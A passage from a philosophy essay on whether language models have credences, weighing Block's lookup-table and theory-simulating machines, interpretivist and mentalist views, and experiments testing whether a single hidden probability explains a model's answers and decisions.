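Block's machine moves to a new place in its tree whenever the judge types something, but the tree itself never changes. Whether the machine revises its state depends on whether its state is its place in the tree or the tree itself, and language models raise the same question. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that you have a belief only if you ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. If so, a state that a system can't revise in response to such evidence isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether this excludes language models, whose weights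 stay fixed after training. They answer that a model adapts to what it reads during a conversation, and that although it loses these changes when the conversation ends, people forget things too.

Amnesia is a reason not to require that evidence change long-term memory. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to store anything new for more than a few minutes, but she can still look at the sky and become confident of rain. The requirement would deny her that credence. The notebook would meet it, because its permanent record changes every evening, even though it has no credence about the next day's weather.

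If a language model has credences, some of them are specific to a conversation. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a question five separate times without stating a probability, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to one question depended on which piece of reasoning came before.

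### A pattern that looks like one state

Smolin and Wilder's main experiment bears on whether a language model's answers have a common cause. Their questions came from three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average. They collected 500 cases in each area and asked each model for three probability judgments and 13 decisions per case. Some decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, an instruction to act if the probability is above 20% is equivalent to a bet that wins four points or loses one.

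They then assumed that, apart from chance, a single hidden number between 0 and 1 determined all of a model's responses to a case, and that a higher number made each action more likely. They estimated the number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Allowing two hidden numbers didn't noticeably improve them. For the best models, one stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

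This is strong evidence that a capable model's answers fit together, and it is hard to explain as a collection of unrelated habits of wording. But the rain table would pass the same test perfectly. One number for each row predicts every ticket it buys and every umbrella it takes, though the table contains no such number. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Interventions are therefore still necessary, and so far they have shown only parts of the common-cause structure in language models.

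The evidence on coherence is mixed. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites research by Freedman and Toni suggesting that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability, although GPT-5 did almost perfectly on the simple check that its credences in a claim and its negation sum to one. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that marks truth can differ between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. A better method of reading activations might find a pattern common to both.

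### People and pocket calculators

A good condition shouldn't exclude people. Strict coherence would, because people's probabilities often add up to more than 100%, but Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for enough coherence to make talk of belief useful. Requiring uniformity is riskier. If neuroscientists found that people record their confidence about other people in one way and about the weather in another, nobody would conclude that people have no credences. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly write that a language model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

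The calculator, by contrast, satisfies nearly every condition, although hardly anyone thinks it is confident of rain. It mainly falls short on coherence, because it can't combine the probability of rain with that of anything else. An engineer could fix this by adding percentages for frost, fog and late trains, along with rules for combining them, but it is hard to believe that these additions would give the calculator a mind.

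A natural response is to put more weight on how the system uses the state. Herrmann and Levinstein require the model to use it in a role "appropriate for belief", and Evans's account of the many projects a belief can serve could specify that role. But the calculator has two projects and a person has indefinitely many, and there is no obvious number in between at which credence begins. Goldstein and Levinstein allow that conditions on representation come in degrees. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some of them a little, and they think a language model meets them to a higher degree. On this view, the calculator might have something slightly like a credence. That is less absurd than saying it is confident of rain, but it leaves no sharp line between systems that have credences and systems that don't.

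The notebook is a counterexample to the common-cause condition on its own. The single number it draws each morning determines what the robot arm does about tickets and the umbrella, so an engineer who changed the number would change all the decisions together. But the number carries no information about the day's weather, so the condition has to require that the state cause the answers and also respond to evidence about the claim.

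### Block's theory-simulating machine

The last machine in Block's 1981 paper challenges the view that a system has credences if its processing is rich enough. It is a robot that looks like you but has a computer in place of a brain, and the computer contains a complete description of your psychology. When someone asks for your favourite philosopher, you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". When someone asks the robot, it converts the question into a description of the sounds, the computer works out from its description of your psychology that you would answer "Heraclitus", and the robot says it. Block invites us to replace the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and follows a Chinese manual on your psychology. This person would produce the same answer without understanding it. Block concludes that the robot simulates your thinking without having your thoughts.

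Suppose the description includes the entry "confidence in rain: 0.75". From this the computer works out that you would say "75%", pay 70 cents for a ticket and take your umbrella. If an engineer changes the entry to 0.10, all three change. If you are well informed, the entry is accurate. It also relates to the other entries as your confidence relates to your other states. It therefore satisfies every condition in the table about as well as your confidence does. Yet the entry seems to record how confident you are, and it isn't obvious that the robot is confident of anything.

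The example is less convincing than the conversation machine. Block says he has only sketched an argument. He explains in a footnote that such a machine is unintelligent because the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among ours. But if the theory is good, the entries must change one another in the same pattern as your states. Block could answer that the entries do nothing themselves, because the computer reads them and deduces the result. But the same is true of the data in any program, including programs he would count as intelligent.

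Intuitions about Block's tiny person may also be unreliable. The philosopher William Lycan pointed out that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you would see only molecules bouncing around and might not believe that an experience was taking place. Block grants that this changes people's intuitions, but he thinks a version in which one person does all the work avoids the problem.

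So the machine doesn't refute the claim that rich processing is enough, but it does show how a state can play the full role of a credence while representing someone else's. The same may be true of language models if, as some suspect, they only imitate confident writers. A model might represent how sure the writer of a passage is, and use that estimate for everything the writer goes on to say. An experimenter could test this by having the model write as a cautious doctor and then as a reckless one, and checking whether any estimate of the same claim stays constant and affects what it writes in both roles. An estimate that changed with the character would more plausibly be the character's credence than the model's.

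### Minds unlike ours

Conditions on internal structure can be accused of favouring minds built like ours. Block's condition avoids this charge because it rules out only one way of producing behaviour, so his Martians can meet it even though they work differently from us. The charge is more serious against conditions that say what a system must have, and strongest against uniformity, which Herrmann and Levinstein call pragmatic. They want a representation that researchers can find and read, and they expect what counts as uniform to change as methods improve. But whether a Martian is confident of rain can't depend on the quality of our probes, so uniformity is better understood as a condition for discovering credences than for having them.

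The common-cause condition is less parochial because it doesn't specify what the state is made of and allows it to be spread over many parts. But Martians could make one estimate of rain for betting and a separate one for packing a suitcase. Both estimates would respond well to the same evidence, so they would nearly always agree. It seems more natural to say that these Martians have two credences about rain than that they have none. Experiments on preference reversal suggest that people may be a little like this. A defender of the condition should therefore require one state behind a family of answers, but not behind everything the system does.

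### Tables at a lower level

Every computer uses lookup tables somewhere, and Yetman notes that they are central to human brains too, in the form of rote memory. If using a table were enough to prevent a system from having credences, neither computers nor humans would have any. A condition on internal structure must therefore specify which step a table may not replace.

A system can use a table at one level and calculate at another, as the original Pentium chip did. It worked out each quotient a few bits at a time, consulting a stored table at every step. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that some of its answers were slightly wrong. The errors came from five faulty entries in the table. Each faulty entry affected a great many divisions, so it was a common cause of errors across them. Conversely, the rain table follows a rule to find the row that matches its switches, but this doesn't mean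 that a forecasting rule produces its forecasts.

Whether a system that uses a table has credences depends mainly on whether the table produces a probability, as it does for the forecaster who has learned her 27 rows by heart, or stores ready-made decisions instead, as the rain table does. People can therefore memorize many opinions and still have credences. Likewise, a language model could have memorized that Canberra is the capital of Australia and be confident of it, provided that something in the model connects the memorized fact to its various answers.

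### Structure as evidence

Interpretivists can accept all this research into internal structure but deny that structure is part of what a credence is. They look inside a system to find out how it would behave in conditions nobody has tried. Unlike mentalists, they think that once you know everything a system would do, looking inside it can tell you nothing more about its credences.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) sets out a distinction from the philosopher William Child that makes the disagreement more exact. On pure interpretationism, anything that we can suitably interpret as having a belief has it. Supplemented interpretationism also requires that certain background conditions be met. Some versions of the pure view may imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires, which is one reason to add conditions. An interpretivist who adds the condition that decisions must not come ready-made from a table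 will agree with the mentalist about the rain table, but will no longer hold that behaviour alone determines what a system believes.

The card that reads "30%" every morning and does nothing else has no credence on any view. Pure interpretivists and behaviourists should say that the rain table has credences, while most mentalists should say that it has none. Mentalists who require only a graded state that responds to evidence and guides action have to say that the calculator has credences, but those who follow Evans can deny this because its state has so few uses.

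The theories require different evidence about language models. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the interpretivist case, since a small change in wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest one could reply that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. If models' answers become steadier across wordings, as Smolin and Wilder's results for the most capable models suggest, an interpretivist can credit them with credences without examining their internal structure. A mentalist who accepts the same results still needs to know whether the model derives its decisions from a probability or has only learned decisions that agree with one.
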